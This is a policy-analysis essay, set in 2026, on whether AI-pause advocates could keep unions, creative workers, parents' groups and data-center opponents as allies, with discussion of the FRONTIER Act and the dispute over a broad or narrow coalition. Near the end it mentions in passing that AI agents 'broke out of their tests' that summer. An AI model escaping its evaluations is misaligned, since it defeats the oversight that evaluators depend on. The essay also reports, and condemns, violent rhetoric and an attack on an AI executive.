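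Weingarten made the call in her own name, the day after Anthropic announced its voluntary delay. The AFT's official position, a long July resolution titled *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, doesn't include a pause. AFT delegates meet every two years, so they probably won't vote on a pause before the summer of 2028, although the union's executive council could endorse one sooner.

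### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body with a similar name, started on September 15, 2026, the day of FLI's Pro-Human Assembly. It has more than 50 member organizations on four continents. Tomicah Tillemann is its chief executive and Lara Galinsky its executive director. They founded it with Anthony Aguirre of FLI, Max Henderson of Ergo Impact, and Frank McCourt, a real-estate billionaire who started the technology nonprofit Project Liberty.

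It is unclear who pays for the coalition. Project Liberty announced the launch in *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) and sits on the steering committee with FLI, Ergo Impact, the Omidyar Network (a philanthropy) and Mila (a Canadian research institute). Project Liberty, FLI and Omidyar are the most likely funders, since each could easily afford to fund a small staff.

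The coalition coordinates policy work, tests messages and helps countries other than the United States and China cooperate on AI, but it does not campaign for a pause. It also plans to design AI systems that are safe, open and fair, and to build demand for them. Members who invest in that work will want AI development to continue in some form. Many members are research institutes and think tanks, such as the Atlantic Council. They could supply experts for a rulemaking but could not turn out crowds.

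Most of the pause groups' connections to unions and parents depend on one organization, FLI, which wrote the declaration with its partners, held the Assembly, helps run the coalition and is PauseAI's largest donor. Separately from the declaration, the AFL-CIO, the AFT, the Communications Workers of America and FLI all signed a letter, posted by the labor-aligned think tank the Economic Policy Institute, urging Congress to act on AI. But the pause groups have few direct agreements with any of these partners.

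FLI also spends heavily on the partners' issues. Hardin reports that FLI's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, will cost up to $8 million, about 27 times what PauseAI needs to survive for a year. In March, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Parents could use that form whether or not a pause passed.

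### What a pause would leave in place

Existing models would stay in use during a pause, so an insurer could still replace half its claims staff with them, a studio could still clone an actor's voice, and a lonely teenager could still spend the night talking to a companion app.

| Partner | Main complaint | What would continue during a pause | What might settle the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' and office workers' unions | Employers use AI to replace or monitor workers | Employers adopt existing models | Bargaining rights, training, a tax on AI profits |
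| Creative workers | Companies copy their work and likenesses without consent | Existing models imitate them | Contract terms and paid licenses |
| Parents' groups | Chatbots harm children | The same chatbots stay online | Age limits, safety tests, a right to sue |
| Data-center opponents | Higher bills, water use, noise, loss of local control | Companies build sites to run existing models | Protection from higher bills, a local veto |

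Some of these harms would probably grow during a pause. Many employers haven't yet reorganized their work around the models they already have, so layoffs could rise for years even if no new models were released. A pause would protect workers from systems that could replace far more of them, but nobody could identify the jobs it had saved. A union member who was laid off two years into a pause might reasonably think it had failed.

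These grievances would outlast alarm about the next AI model, but an actor whose likeness was copied by AI would organize against the studio, and a laid-off clerk against the employer. A union that had helped pass a pause could spend the next year bargaining over software and do nothing to defend the inspectors' budget. To keep such partners, the pause groups would need to show them how the new regulator could help with their own complaints.

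A side settlement with a company or a legislature could draw these groups away sooner. Each of the four has already received at least one such offer, with very different effects.

### Unions whose members fear replacement

Unions are by far the largest and richest of the possible partners. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* puts the AFL-CIO at nearly 15 million workers in 65 unions. Two cents a year from each worker would cover PauseAI's $300,000 survival budget. Dues come from wages, so this income would be fairly steady even if AI shares collapsed. Unions also employ year-round lobbyists and lawyers, whom a pause would need and most pause groups lack.

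Unions mainly want control over how employers use AI. In its July resolution, the AFT demanded an enforceable right to bargain over AI in the workplace, a ban on AI systems affecting hiring, discipline or firing unless workers had taken part in the decision, and a "tech tax" to pay for schools and retraining. In August, members of AFSCME, the union of state and local government workers, said in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026) that officials were using AI as an excuse to cut services and outsource jobs. A limit on AI training would meet none of these demands, because they all concern AI that employers can already buy or the money that companies make from it.

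A few unions have nevertheless supported measures related to a pause. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), an AFT affiliate, endorsed Sanders's national moratorium on data-center construction. According to the AAUP, a national nurses' union had already endorsed it. The AAUP said the bill would protect humanity as well as local communities, which suggests that it sees the bill as more than an environmental measure.

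News coverage makes union support for a pause look broader than it is. In *Injury to One*, Wilkins described leaders of some of the largest unions joining Sanders as he renewed his call for a pause on AI development. In *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, which appears to cover the same event, Shapero wrote that Sanders was pushing for a moratorium on data-center construction. A union leader who appears with him may support only one of these. Weingarten, for instance, wants a pause on dangerous frontier models but opposes the construction moratorium, although she appeared at the event where Sanders unveiled it.

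Union money has gone into elections more readily than into a pause. Guardrails Alliance began in June as a $5 million super PAC for tech workers and unions (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Gage lists the AFT and the professors' association among its backers. The super PAC aims to make AI companies' political money a liability for the candidates who take it. That would help keep the companies from buying a repeal of a pause, but unions could support it without caring whether the training limit stayed in force.

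The AFT has also made deals with AI companies. In 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to put $23 million into a national academy where the union trains teachers to use AI. A later agreement with Microsoft bars the company from training its models on students' data and requires it to tell teachers more about its products. Weingarten pointed to the Microsoft agreement as the kind of solution emerging while Congress did nothing (Curi, 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*).

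After taking the companies' money for the academy, she still signed the declaration, spoke at the Assembly and then called for a pause. But the deals may shape what she would accept. She wrote that she was not asking anyone to walk away from companies willing to accept "real, binding safeguards". If a new regulator certified such safeguards, the AFT would probably support a restart well before PauseAI did.

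Union members also have savings at stake. Mills Rodrigo (2026) points out in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that much of workers' financial future depends on AI's success, because AI companies are holding up the stock market. In September, the AFT asked the Treasury secretary to investigate the industry's debts as a danger to its members' retirement. If a pause brought AI shares down, teachers' pension funds would lose money, and the union would have to explain to its members why it had supported the law.

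Gwen Mills, president of the hospitality workers' union UNITE HERE, said in NOTUS's *Labor Unions Can’t Keep Up With AI* that every group trying to put limits on AI was behind because the companies were moving so aggressively. A pause would give unions time to bargain before stronger models arrived. This may be the best case pause groups can make to unions, since a contract about today's software would do little to protect workers if next year's software could do the whole job.

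### Creative workers

Hollywood unions have bargained over AI more successfully than almost anyone else. SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, and the Writers Guild has more than 11,000. If every SAG-AFTRA member paid the basic dues of over $200 a year, the union would collect at least $32 million, plus the dues it charges on earnings. Members of both unions also know how to strike, and the famous ones can easily get press coverage.

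The Hollywood writers' and actors' unions mainly want consent and payment. The writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or making writers use AI, and required studios to disclose any AI material they gave to writers. The guild reserved the right to object to companies' training AI on scripts. The actors struck for 118 days the same year. Their contract required studios to get a performer's consent and pay them before using a digital copy of them, and to notify the union before using a fully synthetic performer. Both contracts ran until mid-2026, when the unions had to bargain over AI again.

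SAG-AFTRA stayed active after the contracts ended the strikes. In 2024, its video-game performers began a strike that lasted almost a year, again largely over AI. The union also backed state laws on digital copies, and it signed the declaration more than two years after settling with the studios. Each deal bound only certain employers, so performers still had reason to fight the others. But they fought over digital copies and consent, never over the size of training runs.

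Copyright deals have been more lucrative. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate websites. The settlement covered about 500,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each. It paid only for past copying and gave Anthropic no license to train on books in the future, so authors still had a reason to bargain over the next model.

A publisher that licenses its work to AI companies has a continuing interest in their success. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, made a five-year agreement with OpenAI in 2024 that the newspaper valued at more than $250 million. Months later, News Corp companies sued Perplexity, another AI company, so the deal didn't make them defenders of the whole industry. But a publisher that earns $50 million a year from an AI company has little reason to support a law that might shrink that company. If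 training stopped, AI companies would also need less fresh text, and publishers might get worse terms when they renewed their licenses.

A pause would still help creative workers somewhat by delaying models that could, for example, make a convincing feature film, and by giving courts more time to decide what companies may copy. But image and voice models can already replace some illustrators and narrators. Many of these models are small enough to fall below the Sanders–Casar threshold, so companies could keep improving them during the pause.

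Online video creators have come closer to endorsing a pause than the Hollywood unions have. The Team Human petition asks for a global slowdown through international agreements, and its backers include the science channel Kurzgesagt and the engineer Mark Rober. Creators like these can reach millions of people without a studio's permission. But no union or contract unites them, and most depend on YouTube, whose owner, Google, is one of the companies a pause would bind.

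Individual artists who are angry about AI can easily join another campaign. QuitGPT's 2026 petition, *No AI money in politics*, combines complaints about the replacement of artists and workers, AI in schools, and rural data centers, and asks politicians to refuse money from the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* had already found little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, data center protesters, and researchers worried about superintelligence. The petition unites at least the first two groups against the companies, without uniting them behind a limit on what the companies may build.

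### Parents and child-safety groups

Parents' groups have the least money of the four constituencies relative to their influence. Parents RISE! and the foundations that grieving families have set up are small and, like the pause groups, depend mostly on gifts and grants. Common Sense Media, which reviews apps and films for families, is much larger. Legislators of both parties find it very hard to refuse a meeting with a parent whose child has died. In the declaration's poll of 1,004 likely voters, 73% wanted protection for children from manipulative AI, compared with 69% who wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

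The declaration's child-safety principles would require companies to test before release whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts, as drug companies test medicines, and would ban products that exploit children's emotional attachment. Executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children could face criminal penalties. The AFT's members want at least a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16. A pause on frontier training would meet none of these demands, and a companion app can run on a model far too small for the pause to cover.

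Parents' groups and pause advocates would both benefit from a regulator that approves models before release. If the reviews under the Sanders–Casar bill included tests for harm to children, parents' groups would have a good reason to defend the new department's staff and budget every year. Pause advocates would have to get those tests into the bill before it passed, because afterward they could only ask the department to add them.

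States have already met some of the parents' demands. California passed a law in 2025 that requires companion chatbot companies to have a plan for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. Parents' groups now have such laws to enforce and improve, and that work will compete with a pause for their attention. They could also lose these laws if Congress passes a weak federal law that overrides the states.

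AI companies have also sought agreements with these groups. Common Sense Media had proposed a California ballot measure on children and AI, and OpenAI responded with its own. In January 2026, the two announced that they would merge their proposals. Common Sense could argue that a law with OpenAI's support had a better chance of passing than one OpenAI would spend millions to defeat. But the group stopped campaigning for its own proposal and joined forces with a company it had been trying to regulate.

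Megan Garcia, by contrast, kept campaigning after a settlement. Her son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, and she sued Character.AI, which made the chatbot, and Google. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the companies had agreed to settle. Two months later, her name was on the declaration, and in September she spoke at the Assembly. She told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill they have sought for years.

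Garcia was still free to campaign after settling her personal claim, but Common Sense's agreement replaced its political proposal. The AI industry would therefore gain more from offering parents' groups a law than from paying individual families. If Congress ever paired strong protections for children with the end of a pause, some of these groups would find the offer hard to refuse, despite Garcia's warning, because their duty is to children whom chatbots are harming now.

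### Data-center opponents

The campaign against data centers has more public support than any other part of the opposition to AI. Voters decided 41 local measures on data centers in November 2026, and the industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Its only win came in Harwood, North Dakota. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 21 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reported votes in 13 states rather than Trapnell's ten, probably because she counted a wider range of measures.

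Conserve Ohio, a grassroots movement with members from both parties, helped ten cities and villages seek charter restrictions on data centers. All ten measures passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. Voters in four Ohio towns, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centers outright. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data-center construction.

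Campaigns against data centers have little money and no national membership list, but they don't need much of either because a few neighbors can put a measure before a town and win. Some of the organizers are also very experienced. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that Black environmental organizers had been fighting such projects for years before the midterms.

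Data-center opponents' complaints are unrelated to training. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. Trapnell adds water, land and noise. A data center is just as loud when it runs existing models as when it trains new ones. Companies would still need new sites during a pause if more people used the existing models, and a national limit on training would not help a town that had lost its fight over one of those sites.

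Local limits overlap little with a pause. A company could comply with one of the 25-megawatt bans and still break the national pause in the same building. An Nvidia H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a data center just under the limit could hold more than 16,000 of them. Running at full speed, they would reach the Sanders–Casar training threshold in about a week.

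A pause might indirectly help local opponents of data centers. If investors expected no new frontier models for several years, they would probably cancel some of the largest planned sites. The villages fighting those sites would benefit, but they might well credit their own lawyers and organizers rather than the pause.

The two causes could conflict. Sanders's national moratorium on construction would end once Congress passed an AI safety law. If a pause counted as that law, winning it would end the ban that data-center opponents wanted. Legislators could avoid this by writing separate end conditions, and the pause groups would need to insist on them to keep these allies.

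Winning locally also gives people a reason to stop campaigning. A Granville resident who has voted to keep data centers out may see no need to write to Congress about one in Texas. This movement has also helped elect officials who can affect electricity bills and building permits but can't inspect a training run. Ruddock reports that Democrats took control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996, and that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine both want to halt data-center construction.

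In September, the House prepared to vote on a measure to shield residents from higher bills due to data-center costs (St. George, 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called the measure relatively toothless and the only action on AI that Congress might plausibly take before the election.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which reached Congress in the fall, would be a bigger bargain. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the bill would speed up data-center construction, give electricity customers only token protection, and override some of the few powers that states, towns and tribes have over the companies. AI Now is not neutral, since it opposes the AI buildout and calls the bill a "backdoor bailout".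 But if AI Now is right about the override, the bill would take away the tool that local opponents used to win in November.

So far, the offer has provoked more opposition. On November 30, protesters objected to the bill at the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. A federal override might push local groups into national politics, because they could no longer win by changing a town charter. Pause advocates would then have a better chance of recruiting them, since both would want Congress to restrain the same companies.

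### The unions that build data centers

A pause could threaten the best market construction workers have had in years. Companies spent a record $6.5 billion building data centers in July 2026, according to Mills Rodrigo, and this accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. Without data centers, private nonresidential construction in June would have been down almost 8% from a year earlier. An electricians' union local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices.

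The building trades have turned this work into formal partnerships. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and reached a labor agreement in April for a Michigan campus that OpenAI will use. One of its members, the Laborers' International Union, has more than 500,000 workers. In September, Hsu and Martin (2026) reported in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that the building trades were already benefiting from the boom while other unions were still deciding where they stood.

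In return, the construction unions give the companies political help where they most need it. Bloomberg Law reports that the unions bring supporters to city council meetings and urge local lawmakers to approve projects. Mills Rodrigo found them leading the opposition to moratoriums, both in the states and nationally. This is the clearest case of a deal turning a possible ally of the pause movement into an active opponent of a related demand.

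Their position has also limited what the rest of organized labor can say. At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, the head of its Massachusetts branch wanted much stronger action on AI but, like other leaders there, rejected the construction moratorium (Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026)). The AFL-CIO describes its AI program as a positive vision built on good union jobs. Even in Seattle, where the mayor and city council supported a one-year local moratorium, the labor council's resolution (MLK Labor's *Resolution on Data Centers and AI* (2026)) begins with the points that data centers had caused little controversy before AI and that building-trades members were proud of building them.

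Unions argued publicly about data centers over the summer. Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of the Virginia electricians' local, wrote in the *New York Times* that people who want to keep streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots should support data centers. Tyler Turner, president of a union of office workers, answered in the *Guardian* that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible.

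Slaiman's argument is compatible with a pause, since every service he mentioned would keep running. An electrician could, in principle, support a limit on training and keep wiring data centers for the models people already use. But companies are building at this pace partly because they expect much more powerful models, and a pause would make them less willing to spend.

Unlike Garcia and the authors, the building trades have a deal that pays them every month for as long as the companies keep building. A family or an author who has received a settlement loses nothing by campaigning afterward, but a union that helped pass a pause could deprive its own members of their next job. Pause advocates might win the construction unions' neutrality by pairing a pause with public money for power lines, housing or other union work. At the July 2026 pace, replacing even a tenth of data-center construction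 would take about $7.8 billion a year.

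## The dispute over a broad or a narrow coalition

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether they should ally with unions, parents and data-center opponents. Some think that no strong law can pass without these groups. Others fear that the groups would end up choosing what the movement asks for. The two sides argue mostly about how to get a law passed, but some of their arguments matter more once a pause is in force.

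### What each side wants

The policy commentator Anton Leicht argued against building a mass movement in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025. He thinks nobody yet knows which AI policies will prove useful, so safety groups have to keep changing what they ask for. But members of a movement commit to one demand and tend to treat a change as betrayal. One demand he said would already be unworkable was a training threshold of around 10^25 operations, which the Sanders–Casar bill used a year later.

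Leicht also thinks a safety movement has no visible measure of success, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths.

His second worry is that other causes could capture a movement. To grow, it would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or the technology companies, and more people care about those issues than fear losing control of AI. If the leaders couldn't find useful safety work for their members, those issues would take over.

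He also fears that a movement built by donors would look manufactured. He thinks the Senate rejected the 2025 ban on state AI laws because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If donors had visibly organized that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed all of it, including the part that would have existed anyway.

Leicht prefers narrow groups that each speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on legislation about sexual images of children. In July 2026, when a large amount of AI money was expected, he similarly argued in *The Flood* for funding many separate organizations and super PACs, each suited to different donors and politicians, so that opponents can't discredit them all at once. He doesn't object to donors who believe in a pause funding pause groups.

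Alex McCoy and John Sherman argue instead for a broad coalition in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. McCoy runs outreach to the left at Humans First, a group that recruits mainly on the right. He thinks the case for safety will never outweigh the industry's money and influence unless it is "allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". Organizers on the left build their campaigns around the people most affected, he says, because those people fight hardest. He says lost jobs, surveillance and data centers all stem from a small group of billionaires and executives whom nobody can hold to account.

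Sherman, a former television producer who is president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction. But he says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", and he would recruit anyone worried about their children or a nearby data center.

Sherman's history supports Leicht's fear that a movement's worst moments will damage the rest of the field. The Center for AI Safety hired him and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the language. PauseAI had a worse problem in April 2026, when police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack. But both cases were about extinction, so limiting the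 message to that subject would not have protected anyone.

PauseAI wants many kinds of members but only one demand. Da Rui and Fournes say the movement needs people from across the political mainstream to reach critical mass within two to three years. They keep their distance from groups that draw on general anger at AI, and they rely on the federation's charter to hold chapters to the demand. They also call the pause an instrument they would give up for a better one. In principle, that answers Leicht's point about outdated demands, but the leaders would then have to persuade thousands of people who had joined to win a pause to accept the change.

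*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that people in AI safety should engage in whatever politics their central aims require, and keep quiet about immigration, housing and the Middle East. Those aims are that humanity neither dies nor loses all its power. People sometimes misread the essay as a call to talk only about extinction. It gives the example of an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth and testifies before Congress, but whose audience would start to doubt the asteroid because she posts constantly about zoning in between.

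That rule would allow a pause group to ally with a union over AI, but probably not to endorse the union's candidate for governor. The essay's main example is climate change, which became partisan despite a universal message, partly because fossil-fuel companies spent billions to make it so and partly because activists took sides on everything else. A commenter objected that the split is less complete than the essay suggests, since almost half of the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, favor climate action.

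### The Great American AI Act

The two approaches clashed in June 2026 over a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte. The draft offered federal rules for the most advanced AI in return for limits on state laws.

The safety half was substantial, though it wouldn't have paused anything. It would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, $100 million a year and the power to write rules. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day. Licensed outside firms would have audited their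 precautions.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called this the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. A federal agency could set a minimum standard for what companies publish, whereas xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's law by publishing a cursory document. Bullock also found gaps. For example, an auditor could judge a company's precautions inadequate, but it isn't clear that the company would have to improve them.

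In exchange, the industry would have got preemption, a federal override of state laws. For three years, states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft's sponsors expected this to displace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and a few others. Bullock thought courts would apply it more broadly, judging state laws by their effects rather than their wording. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be preempted if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. States would also have lost the chance to pass stronger laws from 2027 through 2029. Bullock concluded that the draft as written would do more harm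 than good.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group connected to Public First, began advertising in Trahan's home state against preemption a few days before the draft came out. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, said the draft would turn the floor under state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed preemption.

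Leicht liked the draft and thought the safety groups had rejected it too quickly. He pointed out that ARI's advertisements didn't mention the safety provisions, and that one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He traced the campaign to two choices. The groups had bet that waiting would bring better terms, and they had committed to the alliance that defeated the ban on state laws in 2025. That alliance was very good at stopping things, he wrote, but most of its members, including child-safety groups, unions and populists, would never trade state laws for rules on frontier AI. He considered both choices reasonable and doubted that the bill could have passed anyway. He worried more that the next legislator considering an unusual compromise might now expect an attack advertisement.

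Bullock was more optimistic about the alliance. He predicted that most of the AI safety community and several other opponents, such as child-safety advocates, would support the bill or stay neutral if it displaced only state laws that matched its own provisions. If he is right, these groups objected to how much state law the bill would displace and would have accepted a narrower bill.

The sponsors have since moved a long way toward the critics.

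| Version | What it would override | What states could keep |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | General laws, and rules on using or deploying AI |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on developers covering risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, state purchasing |
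| Trahan's November summary | Laws weaker than the federal one | Any law more protective than the federal one |

On July 23, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which reworked the draft's provisions on frontier AI. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed some revisions but objected that preemption would start immediately, while the new auditing system would take years to set up. Other groups were more favorable. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called the bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In August, a policy manager at Steinhauser's alliance argued in Fortune (2026) that the country needed a federal framework.

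No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The latest change is the most favorable to the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a summary that Trahan published on November 19, under which the federal law would set minimum standards that states could exceed. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

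Waiting appears to have worked for ARI, but its coalition doesn't fully explain the result, because AI agents broke out of their tests that summer and Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Waiting also meant that, six months after the draft appeared, the country still had no federal auditors and no $100 million for the office that was supposed to supervise them.

### Blocking a repeal and defending a number

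A coalition that is good at blocking bills could be very useful after a pause becomes law. Opponents would have to pass a new law to repeal the pause, and a filibuster could stop them. People who agree on little else can still oppose the same bill, as Bannon's followers and Democratic senators did in 2025. The broad alliance that Leicht finds so hard to steer would therefore need little steering to oppose an outright repeal.

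A pause could also weaken without a repeal bill. Suppose a regulator proposed raising the training threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, which would allow training runs ten times larger. Unions and parents' groups could oppose this fairly easily if someone they trusted explained it to them.

Advocates would find it much harder to campaign for a lower computing threshold, which might be necessary even if no company broke the law. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given model each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 3 × 10^23 after five years. A company could then train it legally during the pause. To prevent that, advocates would have to ask for a threshold about 32 times lower, which would also cover universities and small companies that the original law did not.

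Leicht's warning about outdated demands is most convincing here. Members who had fought for 10^25 might see the number still in the law and believe the pause was working. The halving rate is only an illustration. A pause might slow this kind of research but wouldn't stop it, since people could still experiment on smaller models.

A broad coalition therefore needs at least a few people who read the technical text closely. ARI noticed that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws years before the federal audits were ready, and advocates would have to find the same sort of flaw in a regulator's draft rules. ARI could do this for its allies after a win, but they would have to be willing to act on its advice. If Leicht describes ARI's advertisements fairly, they gave people a reason to oppose preemption without explaining anything about audits. Supporters recruited that way may not respond when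 ARI asks them to write to Congress about a training threshold.

Large numbers would also count for less with a regulator than with a senator. Agencies are supposed to weigh the content of public comments rather than their number, and they have reason to be suspicious of mass campaigns. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Leicht's fear of looking manufactured applies strongly here. A nurses' union describing an unsafe system in its own hospitals would be more persuasive than 50,000 identical emails, even if real people sent them all.

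### Whether allies would trade the pause away

In the fight over the June draft, these allies refused a bargain that the sponsors had spent months preparing, because it would have meant giving up state laws that they valued for their own reasons. Their refusal therefore doesn't show that they would reject a deal that weakened a pause. After a win, a committee chair could offer them something they want, such as a guaranteed local veto over data centers, in return for a higher training threshold. If Leicht is right that most of the alliance cares more about its own goals than about frontier safety, many members would accept.

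McCoy might answer that people who blame the same few executives for all these harms will keep fighting them together. That is plausible while the companies make no concessions, but some partners have become the industry's allies after making deals with it, while others have kept campaigning.

A broad coalition still gives pause groups some protection against losing partners. Suppose each partner has a 20% chance each year of taking a deal and leaving. A single partner then has a 51% chance of remaining after three years. With four partners who decide independently, the chance that at least one remains is 94%, but the chance that all four remain is only 7%. Pause groups would therefore be unwise to rely on a plan that needed every partner. They would also have less protection than these figures suggest if Congress put something for each partner into one large bill, because the partners might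 then leave together.

A group that campaigns only for a pause has no other goal to trade it for. Congress can't satisfy PauseAI with a law on chatbots, because PauseAI's members would see no reason to accept one in place of a pause. Keeping to one cause, as the "second cause" essay recommends, would also help a pause group deal with whichever party held power. The essay calls support from both parties "an unstable equilibrium" that opponents will keep trying to upset, and they would have more reason to try once a pause was costing them money.

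The many separate organizations that Leicht favors look less attractive after a win. He welcomes public disagreement among safety groups because competition might reveal the best message and policy. While the groups are seeking votes, a conservative one and a progressive one can each win over politicians whom the other can't reach. But once a pause is in force, a legislator who wants an exemption needs only one respectable safety group to endorse it, and the more groups there are, the easier it is to find one. The groups could reduce this problem by agreeing before the win on a short list of changes that none of them would support.

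Bullock argues that it makes no political sense to displace laws with powerful supporters, such as child-safety laws, in return for a bill that does nothing for those supporters. This suggests that a pause law would be harder to repeal if it also included protections that parents or unions would hate to lose. Anyone who wanted to repeal the whole law would then have to fight those groups too. Congress could still repeal the pause and keep the protections, but the pause's opponents would have to single it out in public.

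### Who would turn out for a renewal vote

A sunset clause would shift the advantage of blocking legislation from a pause's advocates to its opponents. If a pause expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, advocates would need the House, 60 senators and the president's signature, while opponents could stop renewal at any one of those steps. Advocates would also have to mobilize people in favor of renewal, possibly years after those people last felt frightened.

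The campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, which Leicht cites to make a point about changing demands, ran into similar trouble. It united people with many different grievances behind one policy, and it couldn't redirect them once it had won the 2016 referendum. The UK Independence Party, which had long campaigned for the vote, fell from nearly 13% in the 2015 general election to under 2% in 2017. But after Britain missed its date for leaving, the new Brexit Party, led by UKIP's former leader Nigel Farage, came first in the May 2019 European elections with about 30%. Many supporters had apparently stopped paying attention because they thought they had won, and they came back when the win looked doubtful. Pause advocates could hope for the same if a renewal vote were clearly close, but a gradual weakening of the rules would give supporters no such warning.

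McCoy doubts that talk of extinction can bring even hundreds of people to a protest. Stop the AI Race's San Francisco march in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. PauseAI's rally of around 1,000 in November suggests he is too pessimistic, though it followed months of alarming news of the kind a pause is meant to prevent.

Polls support him more clearly. In a 2025 survey by Seismic, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. The survey measured what people worry about, which is only loosely related to what they will do.

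Experiments are better evidence of what a message can change. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. They published the results in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. People were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. This weakens the fear that one message must crowd out the other, at least in people's minds. It doesn't settle Leicht's argument, because legislators have to choose what goes into a bill, while readers can worry about everything at once.

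No comparable experiment on AI appears to have measured whether people took any costly action. The closest evidence is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), in which Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Messages designed to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information by 12.1%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased support for climate policy by 2.6%, the most of any approach. Participants could also do a tedious task that paid for real trees. None of the 11 approaches made people do more of it, and several made them do less. An alarming message might therefore attract petition signatures without making anyone willing to sit through a budget hearing.

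Who delivers the message may also matter more than its wording. Besides the Freedom Summer study, da Rui and Fournes cite a 1980 paper by the sociologists David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson, which found that movements recruit largely through existing relationships. If so, a parent in a school group might recruit more reliable defenders of a pause than a better slogan would attract. But people who joined through a parents' group may also follow that group if it makes a deal.

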